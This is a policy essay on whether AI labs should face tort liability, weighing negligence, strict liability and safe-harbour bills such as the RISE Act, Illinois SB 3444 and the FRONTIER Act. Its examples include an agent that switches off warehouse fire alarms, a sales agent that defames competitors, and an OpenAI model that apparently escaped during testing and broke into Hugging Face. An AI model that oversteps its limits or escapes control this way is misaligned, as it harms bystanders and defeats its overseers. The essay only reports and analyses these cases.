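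Foreseeability is not the only limit on liability, though. Ramakrishnan explains that even when harm is foreseeable, a judge first decides as a matter of public policy whether the defendant owed any duty. A car dealer can foresee that some customers will drive badly, for example, but courts have held that dealers need not check whether their customers have a driving licence. Ramakrishnan likewise thinks a lab should not have to pay merely because its model taught someone to program well enough to rob a cryptocurrency wallet. Under negligence law a lab pays only if it was careless, so labs are in less danger than Ball suggests.

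The comparison is also weak because a lab can have much more control over misuse than a power company does. A power company cannot tell whether its current is running an incubator or a counterfeiter's printing press, but a lab that runs its model on its own computers can read a request, refuse it and close the customer's account. Ball himself lists monitoring for illicit requests among the safeguards for which only a developer could take primary responsibility. Ramakrishnan describes a user who shows strong signs of distress and dies by suicide with the help of information from a model whose developer had never installed readily available monitoring. He would let judges set a high bar for such claims but not exclude them all, and he calls it indefensible to hold that developers should never be liable for misuse. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey object to any single rule for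 all AI, including an immunity modelled on Section 230, because different uses and harms need different treatment.

The comparison with phone and power companies supports, at most, protecting labs from lawsuits over users' misuse of their models. These companies can still be liable for injuries that their own carelessness causes. Ball mentions that customers generally cannot sue over a power cut, but the equivalent for a lab would be a service outage, not an injury.

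### The over-aggressive sales agent

Misuse can be hard to tell apart from malfunction. In Ball's example in Hyperdimensional, a start-up builds a sales agent on a lab's model and sells it to a company in a declining industry. After a bad quarter, the company's managers tell their sales staff, both human and AI, to be more aggressive. Over the next few months, the agent defames competitors in a small fraction of its tens of thousands of conversations with customers. Everyone agrees that a competitor can sue somebody, but it is unclear whom.

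The competitor's lawyers would probably start with the managers, whose instruction to the agent is in writing. The managers would reply that "be more aggressive" does not mean "lie". They would blame the start-up, which marketed the agent for sales work and should have expected such requests. The start-up would say that it had only added instructions and software tools to the lab's model, and that the lies came from the model. The lab would say that it never saw the managers' prompt and could not test its model in every line of business.

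A jury could still consider what each of them might reasonably have done. The managers could have read a sample of the conversations. The start-up could have tried the agent with aggressive instructions before selling it. The lab could have tested whether its model makes false claims about real companies when a user presses it for results. If the lab found this fault, it would have a good defence if it warned the start-up, but would deserve some of the blame if it kept quiet.

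Under current law the lab is better protected here than Ball suggests. The competitor has lost sales and reputation, and a developer seldom owes strangers a duty of care against purely financial loss. The competitor could sue for defamation, but would have to show that the lab itself published the statements and was at fault. Courts have also refused to hold makers of sound components strictly liable when another company builds them into a defective product. One reason is that such makers could hardly insure against every possible use, and Ramakrishnan thinks this may apply even more strongly to AI models. The lab would face a greater risk of liability if courts adopted his proposal to extend the duty of care to models that behave like serious human wrongdoers.

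A liability shield covering misuse would not spare the lab this dispute. The lab would argue that the managers had misused the agent, while the competitor would argue that the managers had used it for the work the lab advertised and that the agent had malfunctioned. The judge would have to review much of the same evidence to decide whether the shield applied.

### Suing whoever has the money

Ball also worries that the competitor will not care much which of the three was most at fault. Lawsuits cost time and money, so plaintiffs look for a defendant who can pay, and here that is the lab. Ball also gives the real example of Manus, an agent that a Chinese start-up marketed mainly to Westerners in 2025. Manus used models from Alibaba and Anthropic, and its lack of safeguards caused some concern. If a business had injured somebody with it, Anthropic would have been by far the easiest company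 to sue, however little it had contributed to the injury.

How much this costs the lab depends on how the law divides damages. Suppose the defamed competitor lost $5 million, and a jury assigns 70% of the fault to the managers' company, 20% to the start-up and 10% to the lab. The managers' company has only $1 million left and the start-up has $500,000. If each defendant owes only its own share, the lab pays $500,000 and the competitor collects $2 million in all. Under joint and several liability, the lab can have to pay $3.5 million, seven times its share, to cover what the others cannot.

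The complaint about deep pockets therefore has some force against joint and several liability. But a legislature can address it by making each defendant pay only its own share, which would still leave the lab liable for its 10%. The $3.5 million is also not obviously unfair, because if the lab does not cover the shortfall, the competitor has to, and the competitor did nothing wrong.

The lab's share of the fault may also be larger than Ball's examples suggest. Anat Lior told Axios that frontier labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, although the companies that host and deploy their models may deserve a share. But a blameless lab should win in court. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that takes a copy of a lab's model and carelessly retrains it to diagnose rare diseases. He doubts that any court would make the lab pay for a resulting misdiagnosis, unless the lab had some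 reason to expect the university to be careless.

Even a blameless lab that wins in court can spend a lot on lawyers and expert witnesses. Ball points out in Hyperdimensional that outside investors now fund lawsuits for a share of the award, which lets plaintiffs hold out for longer and hire more of the best-paid experts. Elsewhere Ball cites estimates that only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims. These costs are a good reason for judges to dismiss weak claims early, as Ramakrishnan suggests they should often do in cases of misuse. The same reasoning applies equally to suits over a lab's own carelessness, but it also applies to suits against carmakers, so it supports reforming tort law in general rather than giving AI labs special protection.

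People who sue labs may also struggle to find experts who are both able and willing to testify, which would offset some of the labs' disadvantage. According to Ramakrishnan, many independent experts used to work at the labs and may still own shares in them, and the organisations that test models depend on the labs for access.

### Benefits that a jury does not see

Jurors in an injury case meet the victim but not the people the product helped. Ball writes in Hyperdimensional that jurors are supposed to weigh a technology's benefits against its risks, but the benefits are often subtle and widely spread while the risks are obvious.

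The lab has its own reason to undervalue those benefits, because customers and strangers receive most of them. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a million answers are worth $2 million to the people who ask, earn the lab $100,000, and lead to $1 million of harm on average. Society gains a net $1 million. Under strict liability, however, the lab loses $900,000 by answering, so it trains the model to refuse. Under negligence, if courts accept that answering was reasonable, the lab keeps its $100,000 and has no reason to refuse.

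Gabriel Weil, who favours strict liability, would deal with widespread effects outside the courts. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, he said that lawsuits work well for concentrated harms, such as a driver hitting somebody, while a tax may suit pollution better. Similarly, he thinks the government should subsidise the kinds of AI development that benefit people who do not pay for them. Ramakrishnan replies that an ordinary subsidy is not targeted enough. A $1 million research grant would make the lab richer, but the lab would still save $900,000 by refusing the medical questions. The subsidy would have to reward those particular answers, and officials would need considerable expertise to set it.

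Ramakrishnan seems right about this, but his argument shows only that negligence is a better rule than strict liability, and negligence is already the rule labs mostly face. To justify a shield, one would also have to show that juries will misjudge what was reasonable so often that labs refuse useful requests anyway. Ramakrishnan accepts that this could happen to some extent, and relies on judges to screen out the weaker claims.

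If juries do make this mistake often, the argument applies to a lab's own conduct as well as to misuse, since the lab decides how freely its model answers. The argument is fairly persuasive for medical advice but much less so for an agent that switches off fire alarms, because nobody benefits from that behaviour.

### Candour as evidence

Ball's essay in Hyperdimensional includes an imaginary cross-examination. The plaintiff's lawyer asks whether AI developers can predict what their models will produce, and whether they really understand how the models work. The company has to answer "not exactly" to both. The lawyer then brings up the company's published safety plan, which acknowledges that agents might do harm. The lawyer concludes that the company knew about the risks and released the model anyway, an argument that would be harder to make against a company that had never looked for them.

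The Hugging Face incident partly supports his argument, because anyone who sues over the break-in can use OpenAI's published account of the earlier warning signs as evidence of carelessness.

Safety records can also help a company defend itself in court. In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, which Ramakrishnan quotes, OpenAI relies on the tests it ran before releasing the model and on a safety scorecard it had published. In any case, California and New York now require the largest labs to publish their safety plans.

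A lab can still choose how hard to look for problems, and Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence liability, largely agrees with Ball on this point. A company that investigates a danger may create evidence that its product causes harm and that the company knew, which can expose it to punitive damages. Lawyers have long seen this problem in cases about toxic chemicals. Ramakrishnan finds it more troubling with AI because most of the expertise is inside the labs, and everyone else depends on them to discover the dangers. Strict liability would not solve the problem, since proof that a company knew of a danger would still increase the damages.

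Ramakrishnan would make it more expensive for labs to stay silent. If a lab lost a lawsuit and had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, a legislature could make it pay more than the victim's losses. The legislature could do the same to a lab that had never hired independent investigators, and could make that lab's directors personally liable after a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan doubts that these penalties would be enough, so he also wants government officials or independent experts to have the power to check, before anything goes wrong, that labs are investigating properly.

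Immunity would remove a lab's legal reason not to look for dangers, but only if it covered the lab's own conduct, because that is what the lab's reports describe. It would also remove a reason to act on whatever the lab found. Labs would still have commercial reasons to stay silent, since a frightening report can drive customers away even if nobody can sue over it. A legislature could instead stop plaintiffs from using published safety reports to prove negligence, much as courts already exclude evidence of repairs made after an accident. In the warehouse case, the furniture maker would then lose her best evidence if the lab had reported that its model sometimes switched off alarms.

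### When nobody knows what careful means

The labs do not agree on which precautions are worth taking, so a lab may learn what reasonable care required only when it loses a case. Ball objects that judges and juries with no particular expertise would set the first real standards for frontier AI, in whatever cases happened to reach them. Most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so few would set a precedent. He points to the 1980s, when towns, day-care providers, and makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment struggled to buy insurance because nobody could predict what courts would do.

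However, uncertainty about reasonable care can also help the defendant. In a negligence case the injured person has to prove carelessness, which is hard if nobody can say what the lab should have done. In a 2026 paper that Ramakrishnan discusses, Weil argues that some failures come from behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent, so a court cannot identify a reasonable precaution that the lab omitted. He sees this as a reason to adopt strict liability, which would spare courts from deciding how careful a lab should have been. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* also favours strict liability for frontier AI. The uncertainty that labs cite when they ask for protection therefore supports strict liability at least as well.

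Ramakrishnan thinks Weil exaggerates the gap in negligence law. Releasing a model at all can be negligent if the developer cannot control a serious danger, just as a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. He has found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and he thinks a developer that tried this would invite punitive damages. Developers have instead claimed that they took reasonable precautions.

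Courts may also need less technical knowledge than Ball fears. In cases about car design, they look at the manufacturer's policies, its decisions about what to release, and accident rates. Courts decide whether people were careless without explaining how the brain works, and they can treat a model in much the same way. Ryan Calo told Axios that negligence law can push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. The car industry, which has no general exemption from lawsuits, has written safety standards for the software in its vehicles, as a reader pointed out in response to Ball's essay in Hyperdimensional.

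Someone can agree with Ball that juries are poor at making policy and still want people to be able to sue. According to an article in Lawfare, tort law has an important but secondary role, and regulation would probably be the better choice if only one of the two were available. But Congress has not passed any such regulation, so removing lawsuits now would leave neither safeguard in place.

Ball's emphasis has changed. In April 2025 he called tort law ill-suited to governing frontier development, although he also praised judge-made law for adapting to harms as they appear. Later that year he drafted a federal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, in which Congress would declare that tort law, with its duty of reasonable care, is better suited than fixed regulations or licences to governing fast-changing AI. The bill would keep ordinary lawsuits and make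 the largest developers publish their safety frameworks. In 2026 he returned to outside inspection. According to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*, he wants government-certified auditors to check each lab against its own framework.

If uncertainty did justify legal protection, that protection would have to cover the labs' own conduct as well as customers' misuse, because the standard for containing a model that can hack is no more settled than the standard for preventing misuse.

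### Fifty states, foreign money and China

State courts hear most tort cases, and their rules differ. Ball fears that one bad ruling could set American labs back by far more than a month, while they are competing with China and "every month matters". An American lab may also have to pay for accidents involving a Chinese company's product, as in the Manus example, because the American lab is easier to sue.

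A lab can be made to pay damages without being ordered to stop training models, though the fear of having to pay might slow it down, and some plaintiffs do ask for court orders. It is also doubtful that every month matters so much. According to Ramakrishnan, Anthropic gave a powerful recent model to selected organisations, including some that look after critical infrastructure, before releasing it more widely, so at least one leading lab thought safety could be worth some delay.

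Differences between state laws are a weak reason to protect AI labs in particular, because carmakers and drug companies also sell their products under fifty sets of tort rules. The labs also face a growing number of state laws written specifically for AI developers, but Congress can override those without affecting the furniture maker's lawsuit. Ball's draft bill takes roughly this approach. It would bar states for three years from imposing new duties on how developers train, test or release models in four areas, including algorithmic discrimination and mental health. State laws that apply to everyone, including the common law the furniture maker relies on, would remain in force. The White House also wants a uniform national approach, although its March recommendations are not binding (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026).

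A separate worry is that a hostile foreign government could fund lawsuits against American labs, a possibility Ball raises in Hyperdimensional. In most of the country, investors who fund a lawsuit do not have to reveal who they are, and some have overruled plaintiffs who wanted to settle. But a legislature could require plaintiffs to disclose who is paying, whereas immunity would also block lawsuits that have no hostile government behind them.

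These arguments concern the total burden of litigation on the labs, so if they justified protection from lawsuits, it would cover the labs' own carelessness as well as misuse by others. They are also the easiest to address with a narrower measure.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model. The developer can no longer monitor its use, suspend a customer or repair a fault, and a user with modest technical skill can remove the safeguards. Ball argues that any liability rule would probably amount to strict liability for these developers, because a developer can always take stronger precautions with a closed model. However careful the developer had been, a plaintiff could argue that it should not have published the weights.

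That would follow only if reasonable care meant the greatest possible care. A motorcycle manufacturer is not negligent merely because cars are safer. A court would consider whether the benefits of publishing the weights justified the risk. Ramakrishnan describes several benefits: outside researchers can study how the model works, the biggest companies may have less market power, and people defending computer systems get tools that attackers may obtain anyway. He thinks that once many models can hack well, publishing another might often be desirable.

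Liability could even encourage labs to release models openly, because open release can make misuse harder to trace. Victims may be able to use a lab's logs to prove that a criminal used a model on its servers, but if the criminal downloaded the model, they may never be able to show which model it was. Ramakrishnan points out that under strict liability a developer could therefore gain by choosing the riskier kind of release. A negligence rule creates the same incentive, but it also gives the developer a reason not to release the model openly, because a jury may find that the developer had no adequate reason to do so.

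Ball's draft bill addresses open models without giving their developers a liability shield. It would require courts to consider how the developer distributed the model and whether anyone had "material control", meaning the practical ability and legal authority to direct the system in the situation that caused the harm. A developer would have no such control over a copy that a stranger had downloaded and altered. But the bill creates no new defence and no presumption either way, so a court could still find that the developer had been careless.

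This is a sensible compromise, because a developer that cannot control a model after publishing it could still have decided not to publish it. Suppose its own tests had shown that the model gave real help with making a biological weapon, and it released the weights anyway. Victims of an attack would be objecting to a decision the developer made while it still had full control. They could probably sue even under the misuse shield that Ball proposed in April 2025, because a court would very likely call that decision reckless.

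## What would a lab have to do to earn a safe harbour?

Ball's April 2025 proposal would give its misuse shield only to labs that hold a safety certificate. Some other proposals require little more than publishing a few documents. A shield with easy conditions differs little from blanket immunity, so most of the debate is about the conditions.

### The RISE Act: immunity for publishing documents

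Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in the US Senate in June 2025 as *S. 2081*. The bill would make an AI developer immune from civil liability for its product's errors if it had published certain documents, but only for errors made while a licensed professional, such as a doctor, lawyer or engineer, was using the product to serve a client.

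Before deployment, the developer must release a model card, which describes the training data, tests, results, intended uses and known limits. It must also release the model specification, which contains the default instructions that steer the product. It can redact trade secrets in the specification only if they have nothing to do with safety, and it must justify each redaction in writing. The developer must give professionals a clear account of how the product fails and what it is suitable for.

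None of these documents has to show that the product works well. A lab that discloses its model's error rate meets the condition equally whether the model misreads one X-ray in ten or one in a thousand. The immunity covers ordinary carelessness, but people could still sue for recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

In the original warehouse case, the bill would not protect the lab, because no professional was using the model. But suppose the warehouse company had hired a licensed fire engineer, who asked the model what battery temperature should set off the alarm. The model's answer was too high, the engineer used it, and the workshop burned. The furniture maker apparently could not sue the lab, even though she was never the engineer's client, because the immunity depends on who was using the product, not who was hurt. VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would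 require AI developers to list training data* explains that the bill leaves professionals' malpractice duties in place, so she could sue the engineer.

The developer must update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new and material way the product fails. If the developer learned on 1 March that its model overstated safe battery temperatures, it would have until 31 March to publish that. It would keep its immunity for a fire on 20 March. If it missed the deadline and the fire happened on 10 April, the furniture maker would still have to prove that the missing update caused the fire, which probably means proving that the engineer would have read it.

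Lummis presents the bill as a fair exchange in which developers are open about their products and professionals use their judgment. This is reasonable while professionals can check the AI's answers. It becomes less reasonable as AI products become too good or too complicated for a busy doctor to second-guess, because a developer that isn't liable has little reason to improve its products, as in De Chiara and colleagues' model.

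No official would review the documents in advance, so a judge would discover a poor model card only after somebody was hurt. The bill's definition would give the judge some help, because it requires a card at least as rigorous as those of the developer's industry peers. That standard would rise or fall with how much the leading labs disclose.

The bill was supposed to take effect on 1 December 2025, but it went to the Senate Commerce Committee and has not become law. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers a selection of bills, listed only one as enacted by August 2026, a law against publishing sexual images without consent. The current Congress ends in early January, and any bill it has not passed will lapse.

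### Illinois SB 3444: a shield for the largest harms

State Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in the Illinois General Assembly in February 2026. The bill would protect any developer that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. It defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 computational operations to train or cost more than $100 million in computing.

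The protection applies only to "critical harm", which means the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have contributed to the harm, either by causing or materially enabling the making or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person had done it.

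The furniture maker's $10 million loss is far too small to qualify, so she could still sue. Suppose instead that the fire spread down a shopping street, and that disabling the alarm would have been a crime for a human employee. If the fire seriously injured 99 people and caused less than $1 billion in property damage, ordinary negligence law would apply, and a careless lab would have to pay them. If it seriously injured 100 people, the harm would become critical and the same lab could owe them nothing, so a lab could face less liability for a larger accident.

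To qualify, a developer must publish a safety and security protocol on its website, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its test results at release. The protocol must summarise how the developer tests for critical harms, what results would worry it, what precautions it takes and how it protects the model from theft. It must also state "whether and how" the developer will use outside testers, so a lab could write that it won't use any. The bill sets no minimum for any of these. It also lets the developer redact trade secrets, proprietary information and security details and, unlike the RISE Act, doesn't require it to justify each redaction.

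These conditions leave other gaps. The developer has to follow its protocol "prior to the release" of the model, so a lab that promised to monitor its model for misuse and stopped a month after release could argue that it had met the conditions. It is also unclear how they apply to a model that escapes during testing, as OpenAI's did in July, because there has been no release and so no release report. And a developer can skip both documents if it doesn't reasonably foresee any material difference in capability or risk between the new model and one it has already evaluated, even though some of the most dangerous models may be those whose abilities nobody foresaw.

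### The other ways to qualify in Illinois

A lab that already has a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's safety and security requirements under Article 56 of its AI Act. That article provides for codes of practice, and the EU published one for general-purpose models in 2025. Another route is an agreement with a federal agency, which must give the agency access to the lab's models for research and evaluation, help it assess cyber, biological and other risks, and allow the government to release information about its evaluations of publicly released models. The lab must then certify to the Illinois attorney general that the agreement exists.

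These routes bring in outsiders who probably know more about AI than an Illinois judge. But the lab only has to agree to be bound by the European rules, and the federal route doesn't require its models to pass any test. If government testers found that a model gave real help with nerve agents, the lab could still release it and meet the formal conditions, although the testers' finding would be strong evidence that the lab was reckless.

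The bill also treats a developer as compliant if it complies with another state's substantially similar safety framework. California already requires the largest labs to publish safety plans, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had signed the European code by August 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have had testing agreements with the federal government since 2024. The leading labs could therefore have gained protection in Illinois largely for things they were already doing, sometimes because the law required it. It is hard to see what extra safety Illinois would have got in return.

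### OpenAI and Anthropic on opposite sides

OpenAI supported the bill as a way to reduce serious risks while getting the technology to people and businesses. WIRED, quoted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), described this as a shift, because OpenAI had until then mostly opposed bills that could have made labs liable. However, the company had asked the White House for liability protections a year earlier.

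Under the bill, labs would remain liable for smaller harms and for reckless or intentional ones. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, therefore overstated its effect when he called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which would require safety and child-protection plans and make developers liable when their models cause a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

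Gabriel Weil told Munis that the bill offered near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for "a very weak requirement". Anat Lior objected to the fault standard on the grounds that SB 3444 would make the defendant's state of mind decide the case, when it typically doesn't matter for highly dangerous activities. She also thinks it would be very hard to prove that a lab intentionally caused harm with AI.

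Recklessness is easier to prove than intent, but as the Hugging Face incident shows, much would still depend on what individual employees understood. Imagine that OpenAI's escaped agents had shut down hospital equipment and killed 100 patients, and that the company had met the bill's conditions. The families would point to the warning signs in May, and OpenAI would answer, as it has in the real case, that its staff had not recognised their importance. If the jury believed OpenAI, the failure would count as carelessness rather than recklessness, and the families would get nothing from the company.

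SB 3444 was probably never popular. Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, told WIRED that 90% of people the group polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. Legislators would have noticed that figure, but it isn't a precise measure of opposition to the bill, because the group opposes the bill and the question, as Wisor described it, was about an exemption in general rather than one with conditions.

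The Senate extended the bill's committee deadline three times. On 22 May 2026, it sent the bill back to the Assignments committee, which decides where bills go next, and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page lists no action since. Illinois passed a different bill, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. OpenAI endorsed that bill too. A legislature can evidently make outside checks compulsory, without offering immunity in return, and still win labs' support.

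### Certificates from private bodies

In Ball's 2025 paper, private standards bodies set the conditions for protection. A government commission licenses bodies that have the necessary expertise and are independent of the industry. A lab that wants protection chooses one of them, meets its standards and submits to its audits. The body certifies the company as a whole rather than each model, and certification gives the lab the misuse shield.

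If a standards body negligently ignores a lab's violations, the commission can take away its licence, and every lab it certified then loses its protection. This gives labs a reason to avoid a body known to be lax. It could also make the commission reluctant to act, since revoking one licence might expose three or four of the country's most important technology companies to lawsuits at once. The commission would find it easier to revoke a licence if labs could keep their protection for a few months while they found another certifier.

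State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, introduced in California in 2025, took a similar approach. The state attorney general would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", each with its own plan for reducing risks such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that escape control. These organisations would certify models and could withdraw certification. An early version of the bill gave developers of certified models a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage. This defence was much broader than Ball's misuse shield, and it could have applied to the furniture maker's lawsuit even though nobody had misused the warehouse agent.

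California's SB 813 did not pass in 2025. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that created the first state framework for independent AI auditing, according to AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*. Early versions of Virginia's SB 384 would have licensed independent verification organisations, but the version enacted in 2026 only orders a legislative commission to study the idea, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports. A state can set up such auditors without giving the companies they audit any protection in court.

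### The Texas defence

Texas has a defence in force, but companies can use it only against claims by the state, not against claims by injured people. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, prohibits a short list of practices, including developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. Penalties can reach $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot fix.

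A company has a defence if it discovered the violation through its own internal review while substantially complying with a recognised framework for managing AI risk. The act names the generative AI profile published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and accepts other nationally or internationally recognised frameworks. Following a framework is not enough unless the company also found the violation. It can also rely on discoveries made through testing or other people's feedback. A company is not liable merely because somebody else used its system in a prohibited way.

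This rewards a company for looking for problems, which Ball fears lawsuits discourage. But the federal profile describes a process for identifying and managing risks and does not set a level of safety that a model must reach, so two companies could follow it and end up with very different products. The defence also does not apply to negligence or product liability claims. If the warehouse were in Houston, the furniture maker could sue the lab even if the lab had followed the framework faithfully, though the lab would no doubt present its compliance to the jury as evidence.

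### Federal bills that protect only the checkers

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require large labs to write and follow a safety framework, and to hire licensed independent verification organisations to audit them and judge whether the framework is adequate. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office lists immunity for the verifiers from claims for losses caused by a model they have audited, but lists none for the labs.

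For three years, the draft would also override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but the sponsors expressly preserved common-law remedies. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) confirms that these include product liability claims. The furniture maker could therefore still sue the lab even if the lab's verifier had approved everything the lab did.

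In July, the two representatives introduced a narrower bill in the US House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would make verification compulsory only for "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. A licensed verifier would report on each of these developers at least every six months, covering models the lab used internally as well as those it released. Labs that broke these rules could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

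Under the July bill, a lab that passed verification would get no immunity, no cap on damages and no presumption that it had been careful. A good report might help the lab persuade a jury, and a bad one would help the plaintiff.

The verifiers, by contrast, would have almost complete immunity. Nobody could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by its wilful misconduct. Someone who lost only property could not sue, even if the verifier had deliberately approved a dangerous model. Anyone who could sue would need clear and convincing evidence, which is more than civil cases usually require. A verifier that had acted consistently with its legal obligations could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

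The bill gives verifiers immunity because a firm with a few hundred employees could not pay for a disaster that killed thousands, and might not enter the business if it had to bear that risk. But the immunity removes one of the verifier's reasons to be careful. The bill relies instead on the threat of losing a licence, which works only if officials notice bad verification before a catastrophe happens.

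The July bill's preemption clause is less explicit than the June draft's. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers about safety disclosures, outside audits and incident reports, whether by a law, an order or an "other requirement". The Supreme Court has sometimes read the word "requirement" in federal statutes to include duties under tort law. A lab could therefore argue that a jury may not find it negligent for failing to hire outside testers. The argument would probably fail, because the bill preserves generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers. Still, if the bill named the common law, as the June draft did, the furniture maker's lawyers would not have to argue the point.

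The July bill is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan is now rewriting it without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November she released a summary of a version that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, and that the full text had not appeared ten days later.

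Two more federal proposals appeared by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a lab releases an advanced model, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. The SAFE draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which is close to the opposite of a safe harbour. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January. A federal shield for labs now seems less likely than when Lummis introduced hers, although sponsors could still bargain over liability if they need Republican votes or the president's signature.

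### The designs compared

| Design | Who could qualify | What they must do | Who checks | What they gain | What forfeits it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Developers of AI products that licensed professionals use for clients | Publish a model card, a specification and known limits; update them within 30 days | Nobody in advance | Immunity for the product's errors | Recklessness, wilful misconduct, or a missing update that causes harm | Senate committee |
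| Illinois SB 3444 | Developers of frontier models | Publish a protocol, follow it before release and publish a report; or use an EU, federal or other-state route | Nobody in advance on the main route | Immunity for harm to 100 or more people or $1 billion of property | Intent, recklessness or failure to meet the conditions | Back in the Assignments committee |
| Ball's 2025 proposal | Labs that opt in | Meet a private body's standards | The private body, under a government commission | Immunity for other people's misuse | Recklessness, deceit, gross negligence, or loss of the certifier's licence | Proposal only |
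| California SB 813, early version | Developers of certified models | Obtain a private certificate | The private body, under the attorney general | A defence to injury and property claims | Loss of the certificate | Did not pass in 2025 |
| Texas act | Companies facing a state enforcement action | Find the violation by internal review while following a recognised risk framework | The attorney general and the court, afterwards | A defence to state penalties only | Not substantially following the framework | In force |
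| Great American AI Act draft | Verifiers, not labs | Hold a federal licence | The Commerce Department | Immunity for verifiers; nothing for labs | Loss of licence for serious failures | Followed by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Verifiers, not labs | Hold a federal licence | The Commerce Department | Near-total immunity for verifiers; nothing for labs | Wilful misconduct that kills or seriously injures | House committee; under revision |

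Of these designs, only the early version of SB 813 might have blocked the furniture maker's original claim. The others would not have, because the fire was too small, because it involved no licensed professional or misuse, or because the defence applies only to claims brought by the state.

### How demanding is the standard?

A condition improves safety only if it makes a lab do something it would not otherwise have done. The RISE Act could improve safety by getting labs that now keep their specifications secret to publish them, so that professionals learn when not to trust the product. SB 3444 would probably not improve safety at the leading labs, because they already publish safety plans.

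Letting labs write their own conditions can discourage strict ones. Suppose one lab's protocol promises forty tests and another's promises five. If each skips one test before release, both have broken their protocols and may lose the safe harbour, but the lab that promised forty had many more chances to slip. Its lawyers will advise it to promise less next time. The lab might still run all forty tests, but customers and regulators could no longer hold it to them. A legislature could avoid this by setting a minimum itself or having an outside body approve each protocol.

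The value of outside approval also depends on the test the checker applies. FRONTIER Act verifiers would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That test is easier to pass than it sounds. A model worth $50 billion to the public with $10 billion of expected harm would pass, even if the lab could have halved that harm with a $100 million test it chose not to run. A negligence jury would ask about the missing test. If Congress attached a liability shield to the verifier's approval without changing the verifier's test, the shield would protect labs that had skipped cheap and valuable precautions.

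A standard can also be so demanding that no lab joins. Labs will join an optional scheme only if they face enough liability without it, so if lawmakers weakened ordinary tort law first, they would have less to offer labs in exchange for safety measures later.

### Does the standard keep up?

The labs' models change every few months, but a statute may last for decades. A legislature writing a list of tests in early 2026 might well have focused on what customers could do with a released model. By July, the most prominent accident involved an unreleased OpenAI model that no customer was using.

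Texas's law refers to the latest version of the federal profile, so its defence changes whenever the agency revises the document. The RISE Act's comparison with industry peers can also change without a new vote in Congress. The FRONTIER Act would require officials to review the requirements for labs' frameworks every year and would let them revoke the licence of a verifier whose methods had become obsolete. Verifiers would have seven days to report new information that undermined an earlier approval.

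Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, defends this approach, arguing that licensing verifiers is more flexible than fixing technical standards in law. The argument is persuasive for technical details, but it doesn't address certificates that have gone out of date. If a verifier approves a model in March and researchers discover a new danger in May, a safe harbour that depends on the March certificate would still protect the lab from liability for accidents in June. The RISE Act's 30-day rule is one way to deal with this, though it only requires the lab to disclose the danger, not to act on it.

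### Who pays the checker?

A verifier that depends on a lab's fees has a reason to keep the lab happy. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, wants a competitive market of verifiers. Competition would help if labs wanted to learn about their own risks, but labs that mainly want protection from lawsuits may choose the verifier that grants it with the least scrutiny.

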